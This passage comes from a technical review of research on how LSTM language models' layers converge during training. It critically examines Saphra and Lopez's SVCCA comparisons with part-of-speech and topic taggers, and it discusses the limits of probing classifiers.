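where sim is SVCCA, PWCCA or some other score. Every curve ends at exactly 1, because the two matrices are identical at $t = T$. What differs between layers is how early the curve gets close to 1.

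Raghu and colleagues proposed this use of SVCCA when they introduced the method. SVCCA takes less compute than methods that train an auxiliary network for every comparison, so they could compare every layer at each recorded step with every layer of the final network. This gives a grid of scores for each step. The scores on the diagonal compare each layer with its own final state, and plotting them across steps gives the curves. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) applied the same design with CKA to Pythia, a family of Transformer language models.

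A layer's final state is its state at the end of training, not at the end of a text. Morcos and colleagues distinguish training time, over which the weights change, from sequence time, the number of words the network has read so far. In their LSTMs, the hidden state varied so much over sequence time that, in a 20-step sequence, even CCA found little similarity to the state at the last position until late in the sequence. This variation does not affect the layer curves, because matching rows of $H_\ell^{(t)}$ and $H_\ell^{(T)}$ come from the same word in the same context.

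A checkpoint and the final model are also the same network at different points in training, so their units correspond. For example, unit 3 of h1 at epoch 5 became unit 3 of h1 at epoch 50. Measures that are not invariant to linear maps, such as the Euclidean distance between hidden states, therefore make sense here, though they would not between two separately trained networks. But these measures count a rotation of the layer as a change even if the next layer's weights have rotated to match, whereas CCA is unaffected by the rotation.

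### Lower layers first on small corpora

Raghu and colleagues worked mainly with two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a residual network, trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. In both, layers settled in order from the input upward, except for the very top layers. The researchers used this pattern to justify freezing lower layers early in training.

The original SVCCA paper has one plot on language, in its appendix. In a stacked LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, whose usual training set has a little under a million words, the lower layers converge faster than the upper ones. Saphra and Lopez describe the model as having five layers. The caption doesn't give the optimiser or the layer sizes, and nothing indicates repeated runs, so the plot is best taken as a check that the result for image models was not peculiar to images.

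Morcos and colleagues trained LSTMs on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, which has about two million words, using the public awd-lstm-lm code base. They kept its hyperparameters but left out its fine-tuning stage and its cache, which raises the probability of recently seen words. At each point in training, they computed the PWCCA distance between each layer and its final version.

In the shallow models, early layers approached their final representations before later layers did on both corpora. A deeper LSTM trained on WikiText-2 behaved similarly, but the result changed noticeably when the analysis used the unweighted mean of the correlations.

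They concluded that the weighted mean shows the order more accurately, and supported this with cosine and Euclidean distances, which also gave a bottom-up order but with much more noise. This is fair evidence that the bottom-up order is not an artifact of PWCCA. It is weaker evidence that PWCCA is right and the plain mean wrong, because distances between hidden states also depend mostly on the units with large activations, so all three measures that agree give more weight to the high-variance part of a layer. The high-variance parts of the lower layers could settle first while the many low-variance directions settle in some other order. In that case, the weighted and unweighted curves would both be accurate, but about different parts of each layer.

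Saphra later called the LSTM results in both papers tangential and compared using these two corpora to using MNIST, a very small set of handwritten digits, in computer vision.

### Directions that settle and directions that drift

The mean correlation gave a different result because a layer does not converge all at once. Morcos and colleagues examined this in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and in two LSTMs, one trained on the Penn Treebank and the other on WikiText-2. For many values of $t$, they plotted the full sorted list of canonical correlations between a layer at time $t$ and the same layer at the end of training, rather than averaging them.

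In each network, performance had almost reached its final level by a time $t_0$, but many of the correlations were still well below 1 then and kept changing afterwards.

They then asked whether the directions that settle early stay put. The procedure was:

1. Run CCA between a layer at an early time, $t_{early}$, and the same layer halfway through training, at $T/2$.
2. Keep the 100 directions with the highest correlations as the stable set, and the 100 with the lowest as the unstable set.
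3. Compare each set with the whole layer at every other time after $t_{early}$.

The stable set remained similar to the layer throughout training, while the unstable set quickly lost its correlation with the layer. The directions were chosen by their correlation at $T/2$, which guarantees the result at that point and causes the spike there in the curves for the unstable set. The rest of the curve is informative, especially the second half of training, which was not used in the selection.

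Morcos and colleagues infer that a network learns the representations critical to its task by about the middle of training, and that the noise approaches its final value only towards the end.

There is good evidence for the two groups of directions, but it doesn't by itself show that the unstable group is noise. For the LSTMs, the argument is that these directions kept changing while the loss did not, so the loss must not depend on them. But the loss is an average, so a direction that matters only for a few hundred rare words could change substantially without visibly moving it. Changes could also offset each other, improving predictions on some words and worsening them on others. Deleting the unstable directions from a trained LSTM, much like the projection that Raghu and colleagues applied to an image classifier, and measuring the loss word by word would be a more direct test.

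The split also affects how we should read the order of layers. Suppose two layers have 400 directions each. In the lower layer, 100 directions have settled completely, with correlations of 1, and the other 300 are drifting at 0.3. In the upper layer, 300 directions have nearly settled, at 0.9, and 100 are drifting at 0.3. The mean correlation is 0.475 for the lower layer and 0.75 for the upper one, so the upper layer seems far ahead on a plot, even though the lower layer's settled directions are closer to their final state. The plain mean depends on both how far the stable directions have converged and how many directions are drifting.

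### The opposite order in a larger model

Saphra and Lopez ran the same comparison on their two-layer LSTM before turning to linguistic categories. They used SVCCA, with the plain mean, after each of the 50 epochs. The layer nearer the output, h2, converged slightly before h1.

The paper's starting hypothesis was that its model learns part of speech early, an inference based partly on lower layers settling first. This result weakens that inference, so any claim of early learning has to rest on other measurements.

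| Study | Training text | Recurrent layers | Score | Order in which layers settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Penn Treebank | five, according to Saphra and Lopez | SVCCA | lower before upper |
| Morcos and colleagues | Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 | shallow and deeper models | PWCCA | lower before upper; noticeably different with the plain mean |
| Saphra and Lopez | Wikipedia, 227 million tokens | two | SVCCA | h2 slightly before h1 |

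Saphra and Lopez suggest that their results may differ from those of Raghu and colleagues because their much larger corpus gave the model sufficient training data in the early epochs. In an earlier version of the paper, reprinted in Saphra's thesis, they wrote instead that the model fits the larger corpus more accurately in fewer epochs. Either explanation could account for h1 having no visible lead, because if both layers have trained on plenty of text by the first checkpoint, both may already be most of the way to their final state. Neither explains why h2 would be ahead.

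Saphra and Lopez did not train the same model on a smaller corpus to check whether corpus size affects the order in which layers converge. Morcos and colleagues found that layers converged from the bottom up on both of the corpora they compared, but the larger one, WikiText-2, is only about twice the size of the other. Saphra and Lopez's corpus is more than a hundred times larger than WikiText-2.

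Checkpoint spacing could matter as much as the amount of data. Their first checkpoint comes after roughly as much text as 240 passes through the Penn Treebank. If the lower layer settles first during the opening few million tokens and the two layers then adjust together, a study with one checkpoint per epoch would miss the bottom-up phase. Saving ten or twenty checkpoints within the first epoch would show whether this happens.

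Depth is another difference. In a two-layer model the upper layer is also the top layer, which feeds the softmax directly. Raghu and colleagues noted that the very top layers of their image networks were an exception to the bottom-up order. If something similar holds for LSTMs, the order could disappear in a model with two recurrent layers because it has no middle layers. The shallow LSTMs of Morcos and colleagues did converge from the bottom up, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the paper does not give their layer counts, so it is unclear how strong that evidence is.

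The studies also optimised their models differently. Saphra and Lopez used plain stochastic gradient descent with sudden cuts to the learning rate. The name awd-lstm-lm refers to averaged stochastic gradient descent, which averages the model's weights over many recent steps, and to weight dropping, which applies dropout to the recurrent connections. Averaging smooths out noisy updates, so a layer that has them would look more settled than it would under the plain version. Nobody has trained the same LSTM both ways and compared the order in which its layers settle.

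Of these factors, only the averaging rule has been tested directly. Morcos and colleagues showed that switching to the plain mean altered the pattern in their deeper LSTM, and Saphra and Lopez used a plain mean after truncation. But Raghu and colleagues used the same score as Saphra and Lopez and still found that lower layers converged faster, so the disagreement cannot be due to the averaging rule alone.

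A plain mean, combined with drift, might make h1 appear to settle after h2. The second layer reads h1 through a set of weights and need not use every direction of it. If h1 has many directions that h2 largely ignores, those can keep drifting without disturbing h2. The mean would then put h1 behind h2 even if the part of h1 that h2 relies on had settled long before. Scoring the same checkpoints with PWCCA would test this with little extra compute. If h1 moved ahead of h2, drift would be the likely explanation. If the order stayed the same, we would have to look to depth, data or the optimiser.

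I would read the evidence differently if the gap between h1 and h2 were large, but Saphra and Lopez call it slight, and they measured it in one model.

 A second run from a different random seed might close the gap or reverse it.

### What a comparison with the endpoint leaves out

A curve of this kind measures how close a layer is to its final state, not how good the layer is. The sorted correlations of Morcos and colleagues show that many directions in their LSTMs were still far from their final form at $t_0$, when the models already performed almost as well as they ever would. Similarity can also rise while performance falls, because the layers of a model that overfits a small corpus in its last epochs would still score higher as they approached a final state that is worse on new text than an earlier one.

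The final state is also a partly arbitrary reference, because stopping training at epoch 30 instead of epoch 50 would change every curve. Much of a layer's final state is specific to the run. When Saphra and Lopez compared their model with the final state of a second model with the same architecture and training data but a different initialisation, the score never rose above about 0.64. As a layer's similarity to its own final state rises from 0.64 to 1, the layer is therefore moving towards features that a second model would not necessarily share.

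A layer can also score high because it barely changed during training. A first layer with fixed random weights and fixed embeddings would score 1 at every checkpoint and appear to have settled before training began. Less extreme cases are harder to spot, because even an untrained layer carries information about its input. Morcos and colleagues compared untrained image networks with different random weights and found PWCCA distances between about 0.63 and 0.67, depending on network width, which is a similarity of roughly 0.35. An untrained layer may well be more similar than that to its own trained version, since the trained version started from the same weights.

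The remedy is to record the score before training, $s_\ell(0)$, and ask what fraction of the remaining distance a layer has covered:

$$p_\ell(t) = \frac{s_\ell(t) - s_\ell(0)}{1 - s_\ell(0)}.$$

Suppose layer h1's similarity to its own final state starts at 0.6 and h2's starts at 0.2, and both reach 0.8 at the same epoch. By then h1 has made half of its total rise to 1, and h2 has made three quarters. Correcting for this difference requires the starting scores, which are missing because Saphra and Lopez first measured similarity at the end of epoch 1.

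The learning rate creates a further difficulty because it controls all the layers at once. After four quarterings in the schedule that Saphra and Lopez used, the same gradient produces an update 256 times smaller than it would have at the initial rate. No layer can then move far, so the state of each layer at that point is roughly its final state. All the curves approach 1 together, whether or not the layers had finished learning.

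Learning rate cuts can also distort the order in which layers appear to settle. For example, h1 and h2 might both have found good representations by epoch 5, but h1 might receive larger gradients and keep jittering around its solution while h2 barely moves. When the learning rate falls, h1 stops at an arbitrary point in its jitter. Its earlier checkpoints were taken at other points, so they score lower against the final state, and h1 appears to have settled later than h2, just as it would if it had learned more slowly. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could train the same model with the cuts at different epochs. Rises in the curves caused by the schedule would move with the cuts, while rises caused by the layers' own learning would stay in place.

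## Comparing the language model with separately trained taggers

A layer's similarity to its own final state shows when the layer stops changing, but not what it has come to represent. To link the changes to grammar or subject matter, Saphra and Lopez trained small, separate networks on linguistic labels and measured how closely each checkpoint of the language model resembled them. They mainly concluded that the model learns part of speech before topic. In their experiments, the model resembles a part-of-speech network early and a topic network only later and more weakly. It is harder to say whether this means the model learned one before the other, because the scores also depend on the labels and text used to train each separate network.

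### Tag predictors as the reference

The separate networks, called tag predictors, are cut-down copies of the language model. Each has an embedding layer, one LSTM layer instead of two, and a softmax over tags instead of words:

$$h'^e_t = \text{embedding}(x_t)$$
$$h'^1_t, c'^1_t = \text{LSTM}(h'^e_t, h'^1_{t-1}, c'^1_{t-1})$$
$$y_{t+1} \sim \text{softmax}(h'^1_t)$$

Here $y_{t+1}$ is the tag of the next word. When the word after "these cats live in" is "that", a part-of-speech predictor should output "determiner", the tag of "that". An ordinary tagger, which Saphra and Lopez call an input tagger, should output "adposition", the tag of "in". They chose the next word's tag to keep the second network's task as close to language modelling as possible.

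Once a tag predictor had finished training, they ran it over the test corpus of 191,000 Wikipedia tokens, and they ran every checkpoint of the language model over the same tokens. If $G_k$ holds the tag predictor's hidden states for label set $k$, the curve for layer $\ell$ of the language model is

$$s_{\ell,k}(t) = \text{SVCCA}\left(H_\ell^{(t)},\, G_k\right).$$

The tag predictor stays fixed, so only a change in the language model can make the curve rise or fall.

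Saphra and Lopez compared the language model's embeddings with the tagger's embeddings, and its recurrent layers, h1 and h2, with the tagger's only recurrent layer. That layer takes embeddings directly as input, like h1, and feeds directly into a softmax, like h2, so it is an imperfect match for either.

The method assumes that a language model predicts categories on the way to predicting words. We can split the probability of the next word by its tag:

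$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \dots x_t) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x_1 \dots x_t)\; P(x_{t+1} \mid y,\, x_1 \dots x_t).$$

A tag predictor computes only the first factor. If a language model computes something equivalent in a recurrent layer, Saphra and Lopez expect that layer's hidden states to vary from word to word much as the tag predictor's do.

Saphra later acknowledged that no theory guarantees this. The justification is that, in practice, networks of the same type that perform the same function tend to have linearly similar layers. Saphra also noted that nobody had yet shown whether a language model that resembles a tagger more closely predicts words any better, so a rise in similarity to a part-of-speech network could be irrelevant to the model's performance.

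Since the test text needs no labels, networks trained on different corpora can all run on the same text. The method also requires less computation than probes, because the language model processes only the test text, while training a probe requires running the language model on the training and development text too. For the Wikipedia labels, the language model processes 191,000 tokens per checkpoint instead of about 953,000. Saphra and Lopez report that the SVCCA experiments took hours and the probes took days.

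### The labels and how well the networks learned them

Saphra and Lopez used five label sets. The software package spaCy automatically assigned the coarse part-of-speech tags, which divide words into 17 classes. Human annotators assigned the fine part-of-speech tags, which are the 36 classes of the Penn Treebank and separate, for example, singular from plural nouns. The semantic tags come in a coarse and a fine version, both assigned automatically. The fine version distinguishes a comma that marks a conjunction from one that marks a disjunction or an apposition. The topic label is one of 100 Wikipedia articles.

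The coarse part-of-speech and topic networks were trained on the same 665,000 tokens from the 100 longest articles in Wikipedia. The other three were trained on the Groningen Meaning Bank (GMB), a separate corpus with linguistic annotation. The table gives each network's accuracy on text from its own training domain, with perplexity in brackets.

| Labels | Classes | Training text | Next word's label | Current word's label | Shuffled labels |
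|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse POS | 17 | Wikipedia, 665,000 tokens | 50% (4.3) | 93% (1.2) | 21% (8.9) |
| Fine POS | 36 | GMB, 943,000 tokens | 51% (4.7) | 95% (1.18) | 14% (18.0) |
| Coarse semantic | 14 | GMB, 937,000 tokens | 55% (3.5) | 91% (1.3) | 22% (9.0) |
| Fine semantic | 67 | GMB, 937,000 tokens | 50% (5.6) | 88% (1.45) | 17% (21.5) |
| Topic | 100 | Wikipedia, 665,000 tokens | 36% (19.1) | 37% (16.3) | 5% (81.5) |

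A perplexity of 4.3 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 4.3 tags. The next word's part of speech is hard to predict even for a good model, because English often allows several at the same point, so 50% is a reasonable result. Labelling the current word is much easier because the network receives that word as input.

The two topic networks had nearly the same labels, because the current word and the next word come from the same article except at a boundary. They also had the same input, but their perplexities were 19.1 and 16.3. The gap probably indicates roughly how much two training runs of the same network can differ.

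Perplexity also shows that the topic predictor learned a good deal about its labels. Its loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, was 1.45 lower than that of the network trained on shuffled labels. The same comparison showed an improvement of only 0.73 for the coarse part-of-speech predictor. So if the language model resembles the topic predictor less, the reason can't be that the topic predictor learned nothing.

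In another version of the paper, Saphra and Lopez give much lower accuracies for predicting the next word's label in the three GMB sets: 28% for fine part of speech, 21% for coarse semantic tags and 16% for fine ones. Accuracy for coarse part of speech is 50% in both versions, and both describe the same ranking of label sets by similarity. This agreement is evidence that the ranking is robust to a large change in network quality only if the higher accuracies come from better-trained networks and not from a different way of measuring accuracy.

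### The ceiling, the floor and the other layers

Two separately trained networks will not score 1, so Saphra and Lopez needed a reference for a high score. They compared the language model with a second one that had a different initialisation, and the score rose over training to a maximum of about 0.64. They did not expect the language model's similarity to any other network to exceed this.

The 0.64 ceiling is an empirical reference, not a mathematical limit. SVCCA averages over the directions kept in whichever representation has fewer, and a tag predictor may need only a few. A softmax over 17 tags depends on at most 16 combinations of hidden units, since adding the same constant to every tag's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the predictor concentrated its variance in 20 directions and the language model matched each with a correlation of 0.8, the score would be 0.8, even if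 two language models with 150 kept directions each scored only 0.64 against each other.

As a baseline, Saphra and Lopez trained the same networks on randomly shuffled labels, which keep the frequency of each tag but have no connection to the words. The 21% accuracy on shuffled coarse part-of-speech labels is probably what the network would get by always guessing the most common tag. But its hidden states still depend on the input, so they can resemble the language model's. The similarity score for shuffled labels estimates how much similarity comes from processing the same words, together with any arbitrary associations the network memorised. Saphra described this baseline similarity as high and took it as a sign that LSTMs retain the structure of their input whatever the labels.

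Each label set has its own floor, which complicates comparisons between sets. As an invented example, one tagger might score 0.45 over a floor of 0.40 and another 0.40 over a floor of 0.25. The first has the higher score, but more of the second's similarity to the language model depends on its labels (0.15 against 0.05). Saphra and Lopez plot the floors as dotted lines but rank the label sets mainly by their raw scores.

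They also compared the layers of the language model with one another. The similarity scores increased during training, and neighbouring layers were generally more similar than distant ones. A layer was still less similar to the other layers of its own model than to the same layer of the second language model. This is a good reason to compare corresponding layers, since a layer's position in the network clearly affects its representation. But if the layers of one model become more alike over 50 epochs, some of the rise in their similarity to a tag predictor may come from the same broad change and have little to do with tags.

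### The 2018 workshop result

In their 2018 workshop paper, Saphra and Lopez trained a two-layer LSTM, whose embedding and softmax layers shared weights, on 1.6 gigabytes of English Wikipedia. The model's similarity to the part-of-speech network was high from the start. It rose slightly before the first learning rate cut, then dipped slightly and levelled off below its peak. The model's similarity to the topic network kept rising throughout training.

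They concluded that representing syntax is the natural way for a model to improve quickly, and that later in training the model gains more from refining its representation of topic. They also measured how concentrated the gradients for each word were, and interpreted those results the same way.

The plot is weaker evidence that the model learns part-of-speech structure early than it appears, because each curve is rescaled to a maximum of 1. A curve that rose from 0.40 to 0.42 would start at 0.95, and one that rose from 0.20 to 0.30 would start at 0.67. The first would make it look as if the model had learned the structure almost at once, even if most of the 0.40 came from both networks processing the same words. The workshop plot has no baseline with shuffled labels to measure that effect. It supports the claim that topic similarity rises for longer, but it doesn't show how much part-of-speech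 structure the model had at the first checkpoint, or whether the model resembled the part-of-speech network more than the topic network.

### The recurrent layers in 2019

The longer paper used unscaled scores and a floor for each label set. At the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the coarse part-of-speech predictor. Both sets of semantic tags scored consistently lower, and topic scored lowest.

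At h2, the score for coarse part of speech peaked before the first cut to the learning rate, then fell slightly and stabilised. Semantic tags stabilised later, and topic kept rising. Saphra and Lopez call a representation stabilised when its score varies little over several epochs and stays at or below its peak, and converged when its score stays close to its maximum. Part of speech stabilised at h2 without converging, since it settled below its peak.

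The language model can become less similar to the tag predictor without losing information about part of speech. Suppose the language model keeps 50 directions, the tag predictor keeps 100, and the 50 canonical correlations average 0.5. The language model then acquires 50 new directions that help it choose between particular nouns, and these have an average correlation of only 0.2 with the remaining directions of the tag predictor. The mean falls to 0.35, although the language model keeps everything it previously shared with the tag predictor. The SVD step can have a similar effect. If new directions take up a large share of the layer's variance, the 99% cutoff may exclude an older direction that the language model still uses.

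The dip also follows the first learning-rate cut, when the loss drops sharply, so the model was getting better at predicting words while becoming slightly less like the part-of-speech network. This fits the account in which the model moves on to finer distinctions, but the learning-rate schedule could explain the dip equally well. The cut cannot explain the peak, which came before it.

At the first layer, h1, similarity to every tag predictor first fell and then rose. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the layer starts with simple properties that help with every task, then loses these before moving towards a structure it shares with each tag predictor. They link this to Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby's 2017 hypothesis that a network first maximises the information its layers carry about the input and then discards whatever does not help with the output. The language model and the tag predictors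 have the same input, so their layers would be alike in the first phase and diverge in the second.

The experiment does not test this hypothesis, because SVCCA does not measure information. Two layers can contain the same information about a word and still have a low score if no linear map relates their encodings. The curves also begin after the first epoch. Scores for the untrained model and several points in the first epoch would show whether h1 first became more like the tag predictors, as the hypothesis requires, or was already similar to them at initialisation.

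### Topic similarity below its own floor

In the recurrent layers, the language model was more similar to the topic predictor trained on shuffled labels than to the one trained on real labels, and the gap was larger at h2 than at h1. Saphra and Lopez at one point interpreted this as the model actively decorrelating its representation from long-range context early in training, perhaps to make short-range dependencies easier to learn. The version that Saphra reprinted states more cautiously that, early in training, the model does not capture enough context to identify the topic.

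The cautious interpretation is better, and the result may not reveal much about topic in the language model. A topic predictor has to combine evidence from many words to identify an article, so its hidden state should change slowly and retain little about the latest word. A language model needs a different prediction at every position, so its hidden state has to change quickly. The shuffled-label network gains nothing by discarding recent words, because no word helps predict random labels. It could therefore resemble the language model more than the real topic predictor does, even if the language model represents topic well in a few directions.

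If so, the shuffled-label score is a useful reference but not a true lower bound, because training on real labels can make a network less similar to the language model. A more informative comparison would use a network trained on a different label that requires combining evidence over equally long stretches of text.

The increase in topic similarity still needs explaining. Saphra and Lopez hypothesise that the language model becomes better at remembering content words, such as nouns, as it trains, and that this makes it more similar to the topic predictor. They point to a 2018 finding by Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues that LSTMs remember content words for more steps than function words such as prepositions. The hypothesis is plausible, and it would explain why topic takes longer to stabilise than part of speech. But it depends on how long the model remembered content words at each checkpoint,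 which Saphra and Lopez did not measure.

### Embeddings become less alike

The language model's embeddings were highly similar to those of all the tag predictors early in training, but became less similar over time. Similarity at the recurrent layers, however, mostly increased after the early dip at h1.

Embeddings cannot represent how a word's tag depends on context. Saphra and Lopez conclude that a model first learns properties of words that are easy to learn and useful for any language task, then replaces them with properties specific to its own task. They compare this to the common practice of initialising a network with word embeddings from an unrelated task, which also gives it general features before it specialises. Saphra added that even at the end of training, the embeddings remain fairly generic compared with the recurrent layers.

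Some of the similarity between embeddings probably arises simply because words repeat. The test corpus has 191,000 tokens, but the embedding matrix has at most 20,000 distinct rows, one for each word in the vocabulary, and common words such as "the" account for a large fraction of the tokens. Even two unrelated embedding tables would score much higher than the near-zero value expected from 191,000 independent rows, because many directions in both tables would mostly separate the same few frequent words from the rest. The same effect raises the scores of the shuffled-label networks, so the distance above that floor is more informative here than the score itself.

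The repeated rows cannot explain the fall in the score, because they are the same at every epoch. The language model's embeddings must have moved away from the tag predictors' embeddings, but whether they moved towards something specific to language modelling is less clear. In 665,000 tokens of training text, each word in a 20,000-word vocabulary appears about 33 times on average, and many appear far less often, so a tag predictor's vectors for rare words may stay close to their random starting values. The language model trains on more than 300 times as much text. As its vectors for rarer words improve, they could become less like the tag predictor's vectors only because the tag predictor's are poor.

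### Labelling the current word instead

Saphra and Lopez repeated the experiment with input taggers, which label the current word. The curves kept the same general shape, but the ranking of the label sets changed. Similarity to the coarse part-of-speech tagger fell sharply at every layer, while similarity to the three taggers trained on GMB often rose slightly. The coarse tagger was no longer consistently the most similar to the language model at the recurrent layers. The fine part-of-speech tagger's representations were the most similar to the language model's.

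The change probably reflects what each task requires a network to retain. An input tagger with 17 coarse classes can discard most of a word's identity, since all nouns have the same output. A tagger with fine tags has to keep more, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and a language model also needs that distinction to predict whether the next verb will be "live" or "lives". To predict the next coarse tag, however, a network has to use the current word and its context, because different categories are likely to follow "these" and "that" even though both are determiners.

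This explanation is a guess, and the GMB taggers also differ in training text, which confounds the comparison. But the experiment clearly shows that the language model's similarity to a "part-of-speech network" depends on how fine the tags are and on whether the network labels the word it has just read or the next one.

Saphra writes in the thesis that more granular tags for the current word give representations more like the language model's, but in the bracketed example the simpler tags give the more similar representations. The general statement agrees with the results in the paper, so the example is probably a mistake.

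### Different text behind different taggers

Like the language model, the coarse part-of-speech and topic networks were trained on the articles that supplied the test corpus. The fine part-of-speech and semantic networks were trained on GMB, so the Wikipedia test text was of a kind they had not seen in training. They might score lower for that reason alone.

Saphra and Lopez checked this in an appendix by recomputing the scores on GMB test text for the three networks trained on GMB. Similarity was generally higher than on Wikipedia, but they judged the difference too small to contradict the main analysis. The curves had similar shapes.

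The check only partly controls for domain. It uses test text from the tag networks' own corpus, but the language model never trained on GMB, whereas the coarse part-of-speech network shares both training and test text with the language model. The increase also confirms that domain affects the scores, so some of the gap between coarse part of speech and the semantic tags must be due to the choice of text. A full control would train all five networks on the same corpus. For example, an automatic tagger could label the Wikipedia articles with semantic tags, as spaCy did for parts of speech.

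Part of speech and topic make the cleaner comparison because the two taggers had exactly the same training and test text. In the published abstract, Saphra and Lopez mention only that the model learns part of speech earlier than topic. In another version of the abstract, they also said that part of speech stabilises before semantic information, which is harder to defend on this evidence. The same applies to the summary in Saphra's thesis, where the model learns coarse part of speech first, then fine part of speech and semantic tags, and topic last.

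### Whether the model learned part of speech first

At the recurrent layers, coarse part of speech scores highest of the five label sets when the networks predict the next word's label. The score measures how similar the language model and the tag predictor are at a given epoch, and it depends on the tag predictor as much as on the language model. A different choice of tag granularity or training text could raise a score at every epoch without changing the order in which the language model learned things, so a high score doesn't by itself show early learning.

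An early plateau is better evidence of learning order, but it is still ambiguous. The part-of-speech curve at h2 stops rising well before the topic curve does. This could mean that the language model had finished learning part of speech, or that it was still improving its part-of-speech predictions without becoming more similar to the tag predictor. The tag predictor, trained on 665,000 tokens, gets only half of its next-word tags right. A language model trained on hundreds of times more text might predict the next word's category better, and every improvement beyond the tag predictor's level could make the two networks less alike.

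To show that the model learned part of speech first, we would need to see part-of-speech similarity rise from its floor to a high level while topic similarity was still low. The first checkpoint comes too late for this, because part-of-speech similarity at h2 is already high and rises only slightly afterwards. At that checkpoint, the language model is less similar to the topic network than to a network trained on random topic labels. This is reasonable evidence that part of speech was ahead of topic by the end of the first epoch, but we can't tell whether part of speech developed quickly during that epoch or whether much of the similarity was present at initialisation.

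The order is also plausible because predicting part of speech well lowers the loss at nearly every word, whereas knowing the topic helps mainly with content words. However, probes on the same checkpoints gave nearly flat curves for all label sets, so the evidence that these categories develop at different speeds comes mainly from the similarity scores.

Saphra and Lopez report only one repeated run, the second language model that they used for the ceiling. They do not report how the scores vary across several language models, or across several tag predictors trained on the same labels. The two topic networks had perplexities of 19.1 and 16.3, which suggests that such variation may not be negligible. Large differences, such as topic similarity still rising at h2 long after part of speech has peaked, are unlikely to disappear with a new seed, and that pattern appears in both the 2018 and 2019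 papers. Small ones, such as the dip in part-of-speech similarity or the exact epoch at which semantic tags stabilise, need more runs before we can rely on them. Comparing the second language model's checkpoints with the existing tag predictors would have been an easy check, since it requires no new labels or taggers.

Even if the model learns part of speech first, it may not build on it when learning semantic and topic information. Saphra and Lopez suggest that part of speech could instead delay that learning through gradient starvation, which Remi Tachet des Combes and colleagues described in 2018. When a frequent and unambiguous feature already explains much of the data, the gradient for rarer features shrinks, so the network learns them more slowly. Saphra and Lopez propose to test this by training a language model while discouraging its representation from correlating with a chosen linguistic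 category. If topic information developed sooner without part of speech, gradient starvation would be the better explanation. If it developed later or not at all, the language model probably does build on part of speech.

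## Running probes on the same checkpoints

Saphra and Lopez also trained probes on the checkpoints of their language model to find out whether they needed SVCCA. Probe accuracy barely changed over training while the loss fell and the layers moved towards their final state, so they concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Probe accuracy can stay flat while the representation changes a great deal, either because the label was already readable at the first checkpoint or because the probe memorises which tag goes with which word.

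### The head-to-head test

For each layer at each epoch, Saphra and Lopez trained a ReLU-and-softmax probe of the kind Belinkov and colleagues had used. One set of probes predicted the current word's tag, as in most probing studies, and a second set predicted the next word's tag, to match the tag predictors. They describe the curves from both sets as relatively stable.

They argue that the language model's loss and its similarity to its own final state both change substantially, so a method that detects neither change is missing something. The earlier version of the paper, in Saphra's thesis, explains that the probes learn associations between embeddings and tags. The published version drops this explanation but keeps the conclusion, and recommends that future work measure similarity to separately trained tag predictors instead of training probes.

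This argument assumes that a probe must read tags more accurately from the hidden states of a better language model. But a model can get much better at predicting which word comes next within a part of speech. Suppose that after "the old", a checkpoint gives nouns a total probability of 0.6 and "house" a probability of 0.002. A later checkpoint still gives nouns 0.6 but gives "house" 0.02. If the next word is "house", the loss at that position falls by 2.3 nats, even though the model's prediction of the part of speech hasn't changed.

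Their second argument is that the similarity method is faster, since the probes took days and the similarity scores took hours. Each checkpoint needs new probes for three layers, five label sets and two choices of target word, which makes 1,500 probes over 50 epochs. The similarity method needs ten taggers, plus the versions with shuffled labels, and reuses them at every epoch.

Part of that gap comes from the implementation, which, in their account, runs the language model again for each training step of the probe. If the hidden states are stored, each checkpoint needs to run over the labelled text only once. A linear probe fitted by a matrix decomposition would also take about as much compute as SVCCA.

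### What probes find in an untrained LSTM

Saphra and Lopez support their doubts about probes by citing *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018). That study compared LSTMs trained on language modelling, translation and two other tasks with an untrained LSTM that had random weights. Zhang and Bowman froze each network and trained a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units on its hidden states.

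The classifier predicted either one of 45 part-of-speech tags or one of 1,327 supertags from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). A supertag describes how a word can combine with its neighbours, so it contains much more syntactic information than a part-of-speech tag. The baseline gives each word its most frequent tag in the classifier's training data. Zhang and Bowman repeated the test with only 1% of that data, or roughly 400 sentences. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each network's best recurrent layer.

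| Source of the hidden states | POS, all data | POS, 1% of data | CCG, all data | CCG, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word (no network) | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Forward language model, 1 million sentences | 94.5 | 91.8 | 83.5 | 74.3 |
| Forward language model, 63 million sentences | 95.4 | 93.3 | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| Two-directional language model, 63 million sentences | 96.9 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

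A part-of-speech probe on an untrained LSTM scores within about three points of the best language model when the probe is trained on all the data. When it is trained on 1% of the data, it falls below a baseline that uses no network. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a classifier with plenty of examples can recover neighbouring words from a random hidden state and memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. To check, they trained classifiers to predict a nearby word from the hidden state, and the untrained LSTM did better than every trained model.

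Saphra and Lopez overstate this study's findings when they write that, given enough examples, random embeddings often outperform any pretrained representation. In the tagging results, the untrained LSTM beat networks trained to copy their input and some of those trained to predict neighbouring sentences, but it lost to every language model on part of speech. It beat the forward language models on CCG, probably because it reads the sentence in both directions and they do not. It beat everything only on word identity.

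The two rows for the forward language model are relevant to the flat curves because that model is the closest match to the one Saphra and Lopez studied. Both read only from left to right. Raising the forward model's training text from 1 million to 63 million sentences cut its perplexity from 103.8 to 66.5, a drop of 0.45 in the loss, but part-of-speech accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. Zhang and Bowman varied the amount of text, not the number of epochs, so this isn't the same experiment, but it does show that probe accuracy can stay nearly flat while a language model improves substantially. An untrained LSTM already reached 93.8%, which left little room for the curve to rise.

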